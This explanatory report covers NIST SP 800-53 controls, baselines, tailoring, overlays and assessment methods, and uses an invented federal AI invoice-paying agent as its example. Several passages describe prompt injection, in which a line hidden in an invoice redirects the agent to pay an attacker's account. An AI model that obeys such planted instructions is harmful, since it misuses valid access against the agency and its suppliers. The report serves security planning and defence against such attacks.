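# Security control catalogues and AI agents: NIST SP 800-53, its audit and configuration controls, and how they are extended and tested

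## What a control catalogue is and where SP 800-53 came from

A security control catalogue is a numbered list of safeguards for computer systems and the organisations that run them. An organisation picks the safeguards its systems need, fills in the details, puts them in place and has someone check that they work. The best-known catalogue is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations choose to. Since 2025 NIST has been working out how to apply it to AI agents, which are systems that use a model to choose their next step.

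NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current edition of SP 800-53, defines a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means keeping data from people who shouldn't read it, preventing unauthorized changes, and making sure the data is there when somebody needs it. Examples of controls include encryption, a lock on the server-room door, and a rule that two people must approve a large payment.

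A control is a means of meeting a requirement, which is an obligation or need that comes from a law, a policy or the business itself. For example, if payment records must stay accurate, one control is a log of every change to them. NIST sorts its controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, including AU for Audit and Accountability and CM for Configuration Management. It compares the full set to a toolbox, and as with a toolbox, nobody uses everything in it.

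The main problem with a security team writing its own list of controls, even a competent team, is what it would leave out. NIST drew on practice in defence, finance, health care, energy and several other fields, so the catalogue includes safeguards against failures that any one team may never have seen. Shared numbering also helps organisations share evidence. If two agencies both rely on AU-4, the control on storage space for logs, one can read the other's assessment and perhaps accept it without repeating the work. One implementation can also serve many systems. For example, an agency may run a single logging service, assess it once and let fifty systems inherit the result, though NIST warns that such sharing can create a single point of failure.

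A shared list also has drawbacks. It reflects the systems its writers had in mind, and the public review that keeps it stable makes it slow to change.

### From 2002 to Release 5.2.0

The catalogue exists because Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) in 2002, which gave NIST the job of writing security standards and minimum requirements for federal systems. NIST published the first edition in February 2005 as *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems*, and agencies had a year to comply. Revisions followed in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2013. Congress updated the law in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also called FISMA.

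Revision 5 came out in September 2020, three years after its first public draft. NIST dropped the word "federal" from the title to show that the catalogue was meant for any organisation. It also merged the privacy controls into the main list, added a family of controls on supply chains, and moved the starting sets of controls into a companion volume, SP 800-53B. Another companion, SP 800-53A, contains the procedures for checking controls.

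In Revision 5, NIST removed the responsible party from the wording of each control. AU-4, for example, used to begin "The organization allocates" and now begins "Allocate". The aim was to state outcomes and leave the means open. For a system that contains an AI model, this leaves the organisation to decide whether the model, the software around it or a member of staff will carry out each control, and that choice affects how far anyone can rely on the control.

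NIST has since begun updating the catalogue between full editions. In November 2023 it issued a new control as a patch, after a two-week comment period in October. NIST said this was the first time it had released controls that way, and it let organisations already using Revision 5 defer the change. Release 5.2.0 followed on 27 August 2025, in response to an executive order on cybersecurity that June. It concerns the security and reliability of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

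NIST calls this a minor release, while Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* called it a major revision. The changes fit NIST's description. They consist of three additions (SA-24, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7)), one revised control enhancement, and some edits to explanatory text and cross-references. The starting sets in SP 800-53B did not change, so no agency's default list grew.

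### Who has to use it

The catalogue is mandatory for federal information systems under FISMA and Circular A-130 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency management. This includes systems that contractors or other organisations run on an agency's behalf. A company that processes payments for a federal department must therefore use the catalogue for that system, but not necessarily for its other systems.

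National security systems, broadly those of the military and the intelligence services, fall outside FISMA's requirements. They choose controls under their own instruction, CNSSI 1253, which draws on the controls in SP 800-53. For everyone else the catalogue is optional. NIST encourages state, local and tribal governments and private companies to consider using it, and claims no copyright on it in the United States. Voluntary users can adopt as much or as little as they like, unless a customer's contract requires more, so two organisations that both say they follow SP 800-53 may have adopted quite different sets of controls.

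### AI, SI and the invoice agent

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that has agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. The order leaves the wording of statutes unchanged and doesn't require anyone to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

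Usage is mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages in December.

The order led NIST to rename its project for adapting the catalogue to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, but documents already issued were left unchanged.

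SI already had a meaning in SP 800-53, where it has always been the code for System and Information Integrity, the family that covers repairing flaws, catching malicious code and monitoring systems. An "SI control" in a federal document from this autumn might therefore be a control for an AI system, a control from that family, or both. From here on, this report uses "SI" only for the family and refers to AI as "AI".

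An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The model only produces text, but the surrounding software recognises some of that text as requests to run a program or query a service, known as tool calls. The software carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then decides what to do next. This loop continues until the model judges the task complete or something stops it.

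The same design makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker who can get text in front of the model can therefore try to command it without having a password or breaking into any system.

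This report uses one invented example throughout. The finance office of a federal agency runs an agent that reads invoices as they arrive by email, checks each against the matching purchase order, and pays it if the amount is under a set limit. Anyone who knows the email address can send the agent something to read. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and makes 12 tool calls for each, such as opening the attachment, looking up the supplier, fetching the order and submitting the payment. That is 24,000 tool calls a day.

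### The cycle around the catalogue

An organisation decides which of the catalogue's controls the invoice agent needs by following the Risk Management Framework, a cycle that NIST sets out in SP 800-37. Federal agencies must follow it. After some preparation, the organisation categorises the system, selects controls, implements them, assesses them, authorises the system and monitors it.

To categorise a system, its owner separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Low impact means a limited adverse effect on the organisation, its assets or individuals, moderate means a serious effect, and high means a severe or catastrophic one. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three.

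An outage of the invoice agent might rate low, because staff could pay suppliers by hand for a few days. A leak of suppliers' bank details might rate moderate. Altered payments would also rate moderate, or high if the payment limit were large enough. The system takes the highest of these three ratings, so with a modest payment limit it would be a moderate-impact system.

These ratings measure how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. A payment program that follows fixed rules and an agent that strangers can email get the same rating if they can move the same money. The organisation has to account for any extra danger from the agent later, when it selects its controls.

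An organisation starts with the baseline, the standard set of controls for the system's impact level. It adjusts that set to its own circumstances and risks, and may apply a published package of adjustments for its kind of system. NIST is now writing packages of this sort for AI. Staff then implement the chosen controls, and an assessor checks whether they are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result.

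The assessor's findings go to a named senior official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the agency. An official who accepts the risk grants an authorisation to operate, which typically lasts up to three years. If the invoice agent runs every day for three years, that one decision covers about 26 million tool calls. Monitoring is meant to make this tolerable. The agency keeps checking the controls and the system, and a significant change can require the system to repeat earlier steps.

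### Where agents strain the catalogue

Agents choose their own actions, act under someone else's authority, and behave differently from one run to the next. Each of these traits complicates some part of the cycle.

A developer wrote every step of the old payment program, so an assessor can read the code and see what it will do with an invoice that lacks an order number. Nobody wrote the invoice agent's steps this way. If the order number is missing, the agent might search the archive, write to the supplier, or guess from the amount and the date. The agency can still limit which tools the agent has, and that limit holds whatever the model outputs. Listing in advance every sequence of actions the agent might take with those tools is much harder. Such a list makes a good deal of security work easier, such as deciding which events to log or which functions to switch off.

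The finance office authorizes the agent to make payments. When the agent submits one, the payment system checks that its account is valid and has the right permission, then lets the payment through. Suppose an attacker hides a line in an invoice telling the agent that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent pays the attacker. The payment will still pass a check of only whether this account may make it, and a log that records only the account and the amount will show nothing unusual. Ordinary access checks do not detect that the instruction behind the payment came from an outsider.

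Variation between runs mostly makes assessment harder. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and small differences in an email's phrasing can change what the agent does. If the agent wrongly pays one invoice in a thousand, an assessor who tries 50 invoices will see no errors about 95 times in 100, since 0.999 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.95. In live use, the same agent makes about two wrong payments a day. One correct result from the old program was decent evidence that the same input would give the same result tomorrow. It is weaker evidence for the agent, because each result is drawn from a distribution, which may itself shift if the vendor replaces the model.

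Human clerks also have all three of these traits, and the catalogue has always had to deal with people, with whole families of controls on personnel security and training. Much of that carries over to agents. For example, a rule that a second person must approve large payments works as well on an agent as on a clerk. But an employer can train, question and dismiss a clerk, and a clerk who has caught one forged invoice will probably look harder at the next. The agent starts each invoice with no memory of the last unless its builders have given it one, and it processes 2,000 invoices a day, more than the finance office will read.

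## How a control is written, completed and selected

The 20 families in NIST's catalogue cover the following subjects.

| Code | Family | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Access Control | Who may use which data and functions |
| AT | Awareness and Training | Teaching staff about security and privacy |
| AU | Audit and Accountability | Keeping and reviewing logs |
| CA | Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | Checking controls and accepting risk |
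| CM | Configuration Management | Settings, inventories and changes |
| CP | Contingency Planning | Backups and recovery after a disruption |
| IA | Identification and Authentication | Proving who or what is signing in |
| IR | Incident Response | Handling breaches and other incidents |
| MA | Maintenance | Repairs and servicing |
| MP | Media Protection | Disks, tapes and paper records |
| PE | Physical and Environmental Protection | Buildings, power and fire |
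| PL | Planning | Security and privacy plans |
| PM | Program Management | Running the security programme as a whole |
| PS | Personnel Security | Screening, transfers and departures |
| PT | Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency | Handling personal data |
| RA | Risk Assessment | Finding and rating risks |
| SA | System and Services Acquisition | Buying and building systems |
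| SC | System and Communications Protection | Network boundaries and encryption |
| SI | System and Information Integrity | Flaws, malicious code and monitoring |
| SR | Supply Chain Risk Management | Suppliers and counterfeit parts |

Seventeen of the families follow the minimum security requirements in an older federal standard, FIPS 200. PM, PT and SR reflect later federal mandates. Families run alphabetically by code and controls run in the order they entered the catalogue, so AU-2's lower number doesn't make it more important than AU-12. NIST never reuses a number, which keeps old security plans from pointing to the wrong control. AU-15, for example, remains in the list only as a note that its content has moved to AU-5(5).

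Each family begins with a control on policy and procedures, such as AU-1 for audit. Restating the catalogue's controls is not enough to meet it, because NIST does not count that as a policy.

### The parts of a control

NIST illustrates the layout of a control with AU-4, which covers storage space for audit logs. An audit log records what happened in a system, such as who signed in and which payments went through. If the disk fills up, new events may overwrite old ones or go unrecorded.

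The base control comes first and states the safeguard. In AU-4 it is a single sentence that begins "Allocate audit log storage capacity to accommodate" and ends with a blank in square brackets for the organisation's "audit log retention requirements". The organisation needs enough storage to keep its logs for as long as it has decided to keep them. NIST's diagram of the control uses the older title "Audit Storage Capacity". Revision 5 added the word "log", according to Open Security Architecture's *AU-04 Audit Log Storage Capacity*.

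A discussion follows, which in AU-4 is two sentences long. It advises organisations to consider what kinds of logging they do and how they will process the logs, and says that enough space makes lost records less likely. The next part lists related controls. AU-4 has nine, including AU-5, on what to do when logging fails, and AU-11, on how long to keep records. The links are mutual, so AU-11 also lists AU-4.

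A control enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it. AU-4's only enhancement, AU-4(1), requires the organisation to move its records to a different system or storage medium at an interval it chooses. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. The number in parentheses is only a label, so a higher number doesn't mean stronger protection. The last section of a control is for references to laws, standards and guidance. AU-4 has none, while AC-1, the policy control for access, has six.

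### Filling in the blanks

The blank in AU-4 is an organisation-defined parameter, and NIST uses two kinds. An assignment, like this one, lets the organisation write in any value, while a selection gives it a list to choose from. AC-1 has six assignments and one selection, in which the organisation chooses whether the access policy covers the whole organisation, a line of business, a single system, or some combination of these. The value may come from a law, a policy or the organisation's own assessment of its risks. Once chosen, it becomes part of the control. The text with every blank filled in is called the completed control statement.

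To complete AU-4, the finance office has to decide how long to keep the invoice agent's logs. AU-11 requires much the same decision, so the office can use one retention period for both. For example, a State of Wisconsin standard refers the reader to AU-11 for the period in its version of AU-4.

Existing rules offer some numbers. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has providers keep audit records online for at least 90 days and then offline for as long as National Archives rules require, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*. Agencies that hold federal tax data have a longer fixed period. The IRS's *Safeguards technical assistance memorandum STAX audit logs* puts it at six years in an archive. Suppose the finance office borrows from both. Its completed control might read:

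> Allocate audit log storage capacity to accommodate a record of every tool call, for 90 days in searchable storage and for six years in an archive.

At 24,000 tool calls a day, the office needs room for about 2.2 million searchable records and 53 million archived ones, so anyone can now check whether it has enough storage. McLennan Community College's *Audit Log Storage Capacity* requires "sufficient" storage to meet each system's retention requirements. That may suit a college, but it gives no number, so a checker would first have to find out whether anyone had set a retention period for the system in question.

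An organisation can also use one control several times with different values, which NIST calls iteration. The finance office might keep tool-call records for six years but the full text that the model read and wrote for only 90 days, since that text takes up more space and contains suppliers' bank details. Refinement means adding detail to a control, such as a requirement that the office size its storage for the busiest month of the year. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the companion volume SP 800-53B, cautions organisations not to change the base control's intent or original wording when they add detail.

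Even when carefully completed, AU-4 requires only enough storage for the log. A log containing only account numbers and amounts would satisfy it. AU-2 covers which events to record, and AU-3 covers what to record about each.

### The statement binds and the discussion advises

Under SP 800-53, the implementation of a control is "assessed for effectiveness against the completed control statement". Much of the later argument about AI agents depends on this rule. An assessor breaks the statement into checkable parts, called determination statements, and looks for evidence on each. Organisations can use the control's discussion section "as needed".

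The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024), which applies many of the catalogue's controls to criminal justice data, includes both the statement and the discussion of CM-7(5), on authorised software. The statement requires the organisation to list the programs that may run, block all others, and review the list at a set interval. Only the discussion mentions digital signatures and checksums, as checks that organisations consider using to reveal whether someone has altered an approved program. An organisation that never checks a signature can therefore still meet CM-7(5). The assessor may well recommend signatures, but would need grounds from another control to fail the system.

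Suppose NIST advised in the discussion section of AU-3 that an agent's log should include the documents the model read. Many agencies would probably follow the advice, but a finance office could ignore it, log only amounts and accounts, and still pass an assessment if its log met the control statement. The advice becomes binding only if someone moves it into the statement through a parameter value, a refinement or a new enhancement. So when a standards body extends a control to AI agents, whether the extension is binding depends on which part of the control it changed.

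It makes sense to keep the discussion optional, because its examples and suggestions suit some systems and not others. If they were all binding, a small office would have to defend hundreds of choices that make no difference to its security. NIST includes assessment among the discussion's uses, so assessors can also draw on it to understand what a control is for. But one assessor may rely on it heavily and another hardly at all, which is awkward when the control statement is short and the technology is new.

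### Who carries out the control

A system can inherit controls that someone else runs, such as the guards at a shared data centre. NIST calls these common controls. A system-specific control is the responsibility of the system's own owner. A hybrid control is part common and part system-specific. For example, an agency might issue a contingency plan template that each system's owner adapts.

Whether a control is common or system-specific depends on who runs each part of the system, not on the control's wording. Renting a model complicates this. Suppose the finance office sends text to a vendor's servers and gets text back, while the agency runs the surrounding software, the tools and the accounts. The agency inherits the locks and guards at the vendor's data centre as common controls. Limits on which tools the agent may call are system-specific, because the vendor plays no part in the payment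 system.

Many of the remaining controls are hybrid, meaning the vendor and the agency are each responsible for part of them. The vendor can record that a request arrived and what the model returned, but only the agency can record whether a payment went through, so an investigator may need both logs to explain a single payment made by an agent. Control over changes is also split, because the vendor decides when to update the model while the agency decides when to change the instructions and tools around it. NIST warns that hybrid controls create risk when nobody has made clear who is responsible for which part.

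FedRAMP addresses part of this problem. As one option, providers can let agency customers export event logs, so that an agency can meet federal storage rules on its own equipment. The agency still has to request the logs and provide the storage.

Guidance on cloud security plans from Continuum GRC, a compliance company, tells readers to treat "organization defined" parameters as the cloud provider's responsibility unless something indicates otherwise. A customer that inherits a control then inherits the provider's values too. If the provider keeps logs for one year and the finance office has promised six, both can report that they meet AU-11. NIST says that an organisation inheriting a control must examine the parameters and can't assume the control is adequate just because the number is the same. But the Continuum GRC guidance has the plans of some cloud services describe an inherited control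 with only the word "inherited". A reviewer who sees only that word won't notice that the logs are kept for five years less than the finance office promised.

The agency can't settle every question about the agent by inheriting the vendor's controls. The vendor may have tested its model thoroughly, but not with this agency's instructions, suppliers and payment tool, so only the agency can find out how that combination handles a malicious invoice.

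### Baselines and tailoring

SP 800-53B provides a baseline for each impact level. The low baseline includes 10 controls and enhancements from the AU family, the moderate baseline 16, and the high baseline 25. AU-4 is in all three, and AU-4(1) is in none. A separate privacy baseline applies at every impact level.

NIST calls the highest of a system's three impact ratings the high water mark. It justifies using this rating by arguing that confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on one another, so a breach of one usually ends up affecting the others. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can then alter records or shut the system down.

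In setting the baselines, NIST also assumed networked, general-purpose systems with several users, run by organisations with the staff and money to implement the controls. It did not assume insider threats, meaning people who misuse access that the organisation has given them, or advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who pursue one target for a long time. SP 800-53B says that an organisation facing these threats will probably need more controls. All three baselines do include AT-2(2), on training staff to recognise insider threats, but that training is of little help against a misdirected model.

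An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice is much like a corrupt insider, since it uses valid access for somebody else's benefit. The moderate baseline therefore doesn't protect the finance office enough against the main danger it faces, and the office has to add the missing protection by tailoring.

An organisation can tailor its baseline in six ways: designating common controls, removing controls that don't apply, replacing others with alternatives, filling in parameters, adding controls, and writing extra detail for implementers. It must account for every control in the baseline, record why it dropped any, and have the responsible officials approve the resulting plan. It may not drop a control that an applicable law or policy requires.

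For the invoice agent, CP-7 is a reasonable candidate for removal. This control, part of the moderate baseline, calls for an alternate site where processing can continue after a disaster. It supports only availability, for which the agent has a low rating, and the low baseline doesn't include it. The office may therefore drop it if a risk assessment supports the decision and the change doesn't weaken protection for security-relevant information. A second site is expensive, and the office could spend the money on something the agent needs more.

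AC-3(2) and AU-4(1) would be sensible additions. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain actions, such as payments above a given amount. AU-4(1) moves logs to another system, which the agent's own account needn't be able to reach. Neither is in any baseline, even the one for high-impact systems, so an agency that implements its baseline exactly as printed won't have them.

An organisation may replace a baseline control with a compensating control when the original is technically infeasible, costs too much or would interfere with its work. It has to explain why it couldn't use the original and how the substitute gives comparable protection, and accept the remaining risk. It should look for a substitute in the catalogue first and go elsewhere only if nothing there is suitable.

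AC-5, on separation of duties, is a likely case. It aims to stop one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process, but the invoice agent both checks invoices and pays them. For small organisations that can't divide the work, NIST suggests more frequent auditing, role-based training or stronger personnel screening. Training and screening apply to people, so only auditing can apply to the agent. But a clerk who spot-checks 50 payments a day would do no better than the assessor with a sample of 50, and would miss the agent's rare errors on most days. This is much weaker than having a second person check each payment before it goes out. A fixed rule in the payment system would come much closer if it blocked any change of bank details until a member of staff confirmed it.

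### What an overlay may change

Tailoring adapts a baseline to one system. An overlay does the same for a whole class of systems and is published for others to use. NIST recommends overlays where systems depart from the assumptions behind the baselines, or where a particular technology or threat needs its own controls. AI agents arguably meet both conditions. SP 800-82 contains an established overlay for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power plants and factories.

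An overlay can change which controls apply, their parameter values, their text, and the discussion that accompanies them. The examples below show how each kind of change could work for AU-4 and how it would affect a system that adopts the overlay.

| Part changed | Invented example for AI agents | Effect on an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Add AU-4(1) for every agent | The assessor checks one more enhancement |
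| Parameter value | Set retention at six years | The assessor checks for six years of space |
| Control text | Require storage that the agent's account cannot alter | The assessor checks the agent's permissions too |
| Discussion | Explain that agents produce far more log records than clerks do | None, unless the organisation changes the completed statement |

A control's discussion section is the easiest part to write because nobody has to agree on a requirement that suits every agency. It also adds no requirements that an agency could fail to meet.

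It is less clear how far an overlay may change the text of a control. SP 800-53B allows a community to "add, modify, or eliminate controls", and an overlay may extend a control with new functions or a stronger mechanism, but the same volume tells organisations that add detail to leave the original language unchanged. The safest reading is that an overlay may add to the wording of a control but should not rewrite it. If several bodies rewrote AU-4 differently, an agency could not rely on another agency's assessment of it without comparing the texts line by line.

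An overlay binds an organisation only when a law, policy or contract requires it, or when the organisation chooses to adopt it. Two groups may publish overlays for the same technology, but NIST warns that widely different overlays on one topic may do more harm than good, and it prefers that the groups agree on a single version.

Some bodies also write rules for specific technologies separately from the controls. The IRS's *Publication 1075* sets security rules for agencies that hold federal tax data. Its draft 2026 revision covers AI in its technology-specific requirements, alongside email and fax machines, and puts the SP 800-53 controls in a separate section.

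### The same control at different strengths

This freedom lets a community college and a federal payment office both use AU-4 without either paying for protection it doesn't need. An organisation can also change a retention period in an afternoon, whereas a change to the catalogue has to go through public review. That speed is useful for agents, because vendors can replace a model long before NIST could revise a control.

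Meeting AU-4 means little until somebody reads the retention period the agency has set. If one agency keeps its agent's logs for 30 days and another keeps them for six years, both pass as long as they have enough storage. Suppose an attacker then tricks each agent into paying an invoice to the wrong account, and the real supplier complains two months later. Only the second agency can look up every tool call its agent made on the day of the payment, because the first has already deleted its logs.

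An assessor who works from the completed statement has no obvious grounds for objecting to a 30-day retention period. That judgement falls to the senior official who accepts the security plan. NIST notes that accepting the plan means agreeing to the proposed controls. The plan may contain hundreds of values, so a short retention period is easy to miss, particularly for an official who has never investigated an agent's mistake.

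NIST also suggests judging controls in groups, by the capability they provide together. For the finance office, a useful capability would be tracing any payment back to the text that prompted it. To do that, the office must log the right events, record enough detail about each one, have space to store the records, keep them long enough and protect them from tampering. Passing AU-4, the storage control, is almost no evidence on its own that the office can trace a payment. A failed control may also do no harm if others cover the gap.

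A higher authority can narrow the differences by filling in the blanks for everyone. The FBI's policy, for example, sets an annual review for the inventory of system components and requires automated checks for unauthorised components at least weekly. It also names the configuration guides that organisations should use, including those of the Defense Information Systems Agency. These values come from version 6.0; the FBI issued version 6.1 in June 2026, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). Two police departments that follow the same version can compare their results much more easily than two agencies that chose their own values.

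Shared values can be a poor fit for new technology, though. Version 6.0 requires the inventory to list each component's serial number, date of installation and physical location, among other details. A police department that rents a model over the internet would struggle to supply any of these three.

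## How an assessor tests a control

An assessor checking the invoice agent can follow SP 800-53A, the catalogue's companion volume, which provides a procedure for each control (NIST, 2022). Each procedure sets out the control's checkable parts, called determination statements, and lists the documents, people and equipment that could supply evidence.

The assessor prepares, writes an assessment plan, carries it out and reports the results. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* adopts the same steps. Much depends on the plan, because in it the assessor decides how thorough the assessment will be.

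### Splitting a control into statements

Even a short control can have many determination statements. CM-4(1), a single sentence requiring an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment, has nine. One is about whether the analysis takes place in a separate environment. The other eight cover security and privacy impacts from each of four causes: flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and malice. An organisation that used a separate environment but looked only for security flaws would satisfy only two of the nine statements.

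NIST introduced this fine splitting in the previous edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014). NIST wanted assessors to be able to target particular weaknesses, feed results into automated tools, and check some parts of a control more often than others.

In the current edition, the assessor first confirms that the organisation has filled in each parameter, or blank, in the control. This check is easy to pass. For example, CM-6, the control on configuration settings, has a blank for the published checklists that the organisation follows. An organisation that names a checklist from 2015 would still pass this check.

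### Examine, interview and test

Assessors gather evidence by three methods. They examine things (mostly documents and records), interview people, and test. NIST defines testing, in an older edition hosted by CSDN, as exercising an activity or mechanism under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour.

A payment system might have a rule that blocks any payment by the agent above $5,000. An assessor examines the rule by reading it, interviews the administrator by asking whether it is switched on, and tests it by submitting an invoice for $5,001 to see whether the system blocks the payment. revolveruk30's *800-53a*, a set of notes that reproduces NIST's text, distinguishes documents, such as policies and designs, from mechanisms, such as firewalls, and activities, such as making backups. An assessor can test a mechanism or an activity, for example by triggering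 a firewall or watching a backup run, but can only read a policy.

Each method has a depth, which is how closely the assessor looks, and a coverage, which is how much they look at. SP 800-53A grades both as basic, focused or comprehensive. In a basic test, the assessor needs no knowledge of the system's internal workings and looks only at its inputs and outputs. A comprehensive test draws on detailed knowledge of the internals, such as the source code. *NIST SP 800-171Ar3* (Ross and Pillitteri) also uses depth and coverage in its procedures for companies that hold sensitive federal information.

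Depth and coverage vary independently. If the finance office made 300 changes to its agent last year, an assessor could glance at all 300 records or study ten of them closely. With the first approach, the assessor might notice a missing signature, and with the second, that nobody considers security before signing. If the assessor reports only "examined change records", readers can't tell which approach was used.

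### The procedure for CM-6

CM-6 requires an organisation to configure its components with the most restrictive settings that still let them do their work. NIST's procedure for assessing the control, which grokify's *CM* reproduces, has three parameters and six determination statements.

The finance office has filled in the parameters. Its checklists are the Defense Information Systems Agency's guide to the operating system on its servers and its own list of settings for the agent's software, including a $5,000 payment limit. Any departure from these settings, on the servers or in the agent's software, needs approval. The only operational reason the office accepts for a departure is the rush of invoices at the end of the financial year.

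NIST lists 13 kinds of document that an assessor might examine for CM-6, along with four groups of people to interview. It also lists the processes and mechanisms to test, including those that apply the settings and those that identify deviations. For the invoice agent, the evidence might look like this:

| Determination statement, in brief | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office has documented the most restrictive workable settings, using its checklists | The checklists and the list of settings | Ask why the limit is $5,000 and not $2,000 | Try a lower limit on a copy of the system and count the invoices it holds up |
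| The documented settings are in force | A printout of the current settings | Ask the administrator how staff apply them | Read the values on the live servers, and submit an invoice for $5,001 to a copy with the same settings |
| The office has identified and documented any deviations | The register of deviations | Ask whether anyone raises the limit at year end | Compare live settings with the checklists and look for differences missing from the register |
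| Someone has approved each deviation | Signed approvals | Ask the approver what they considered | Try to apply a deviation without approval |
| Staff monitor changes to settings | Alerts and change logs | Ask who reads the alerts | Change a harmless setting and wait for the alert |
| Staff control changes to settings | Change requests | Ask who can change the limit | Try to change it from an account without permission |

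The assessor then finds each statement either satisfied or other than satisfied, as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5* summarises it. "Other than satisfied" also covers cases where the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide, so it doesn't always mean that something is broken.

Suppose a developer raised the limit to $20,000 in September to clear the year-end invoices, told nobody and forgot to lower it. The office's checklist still gives $5,000. An assessor who reads the live value will find the second, third and fourth statements other than satisfied, because the documented limit isn't in force, the register doesn't mention the change, and nobody approved it. The first statement can still be satisfied because the written settings are sound. The owner learns that the office needs to fix how it handles changes but can keep its checklist.

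A failed finding doesn't by itself stop the agent. The owner can correct the fault at once and ask the assessor to look again. Any remaining faults go into a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of weaknesses with the steps for fixing each. The senior official who authorises the system sees this plan along with the assessor's report, and may accept the risk until the faults are fixed. That is sensible if a signature is missing, but the official should probably insist on a fix first if a payment limit has quadrupled.

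One scan of a large system, with its thousands of settings, can turn up hundreds of small failures. Older FedRAMP guidance, included in myctrl.tools' *CM-6 Configuration Settings*, let assessors combine these into a single CM-6 finding but also told them to record failures under any other control that a setting directly supports. Without that second step, an assessor might report a disabled audit log only as a configuration fault, and someone reading the AU family's results would miss it.

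### Passing without a test

An assessor who only examines and interviews would find that the same system satisfies all six statements, even though the agent is still paying invoices of up to $20,000. The checklist and a printout from August both show a limit of $5,000. The register of deviations is empty. The administrator clearly explains the approval process and truthfully says that nobody has used it this year.

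NIST's procedures list "potential" methods and objects, from which the assessor selects. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, which reprints NIST's announcement of the current edition, says organisations can decide how extensive and rigorous an assessment should be. An agency that considers the invoice agent low-risk can therefore reasonably plan a light assessment and end up with one that never checks the system itself.

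There are decent reasons to give assessors this discretion. For CM-1, which covers policy and procedures, NIST lists nothing to test, because the policy is a document and the right check is to read it. Tests also cost money and can do damage. Submitting a forged invoice to the live agent might send real money to a real account, so a careful assessor would use a copy, which may differ from the live system in the setting that matters. But reading a value from a live server is cheap and harmless, and it is hard to see why an assessor would accept anything less when checking that documented settings are in force. Anyone relying on an assessment should ask which method the assessor used for each finding.

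### OSCAL and SCAP

Much of an assessor's work is matching one document against another, which software does well if the documents are structured data. NIST's format for this, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), gives every control and parameter an identifier so that a program can find them without interpreting prose. For example, in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, the parameter cm-11_odp.03 sets how often to check that users follow the rules on installing software, and its value is "Continuously".

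Software that displays a control has to put the right value in the right place. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* shows CM-6(1) with nothing filled in, leaving bare parameter codes in the middle of the sentence. NIST generates a readable edition of the controls from OSCAL data, and FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* takes its control text from the same catalogue.

OSCAL also has formats for security plans, assessment plans, assessment results, and plans of action and milestones, according to the consultancy Precision Federal. When these documents are all in OSCAL, software can quickly find a control that has no response, or a cloud provider that keeps logs for one year when its customer has promised six. It cannot determine from these files whether a response is true. The finance office's plan can be valid OSCAL even if it gives a $5,000 limit and the live limit is $20,000.

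Checking the limit itself requires a program that reads the machine. The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a set of standard formats for doing this. A SCAP checklist has a rule for each setting, with an identifier, the expected value, and instructions for finding the actual value. A scanner runs on the server or signs in to it, compares the two values for each rule, and records a pass or a fail. For example, to check that nobody can sign in remotely as the administrator with full privileges, the scanner reads the relevant line of the file that controls remote access. It can check a thousand servers overnight, whereas an assessor might have sampled ten.

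NIST recommends SCAP only in the discussion of CM-6, so an organisation can meet the control without it. SCAP also works only if someone has written the rules. Published checklists exist for widely used operating systems, but none will contain the payment limit of one agency's invoice agent. The finance office would have to write that rule itself.

### What a program can settle

NIST's report IR 8011 describes an approach to automating the assessment of most of the catalogue's security controls. It turns determination statements into defect checks, which compare a system's actual state with the state its owner intended. This works wherever somebody can specify the intended state precisely enough for a program to check for it.

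A program can confirm that the payment limit is $5,000, that a former employee's account is disabled, or that every log entry has a field for the supplier's bank details. But a person has to judge whether $5,000 is the most restrictive limit the office could work under, by weighing the harm from delayed payments against the loss from a theft. Checking a deviation takes both a program and a person. The program can detect that a live setting differs from the checklist and that the register has an entry explaining why, and the person has to decide whether "year-end backlog" is a good reason for quadrupling the limit.

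A common mistake in testing reviews is to treat the record of a review as evidence that the review was adequate. If the office requires a weekly review of the agent's payments, software can confirm that a reviewer pressed "approve" in each of the 52 weeks, but an adequate review and a careless one leave the same record. A good check would flag a reviewer who approved 10,000 payments in four seconds, but it would pass one who left the window open for an hour without reading them.

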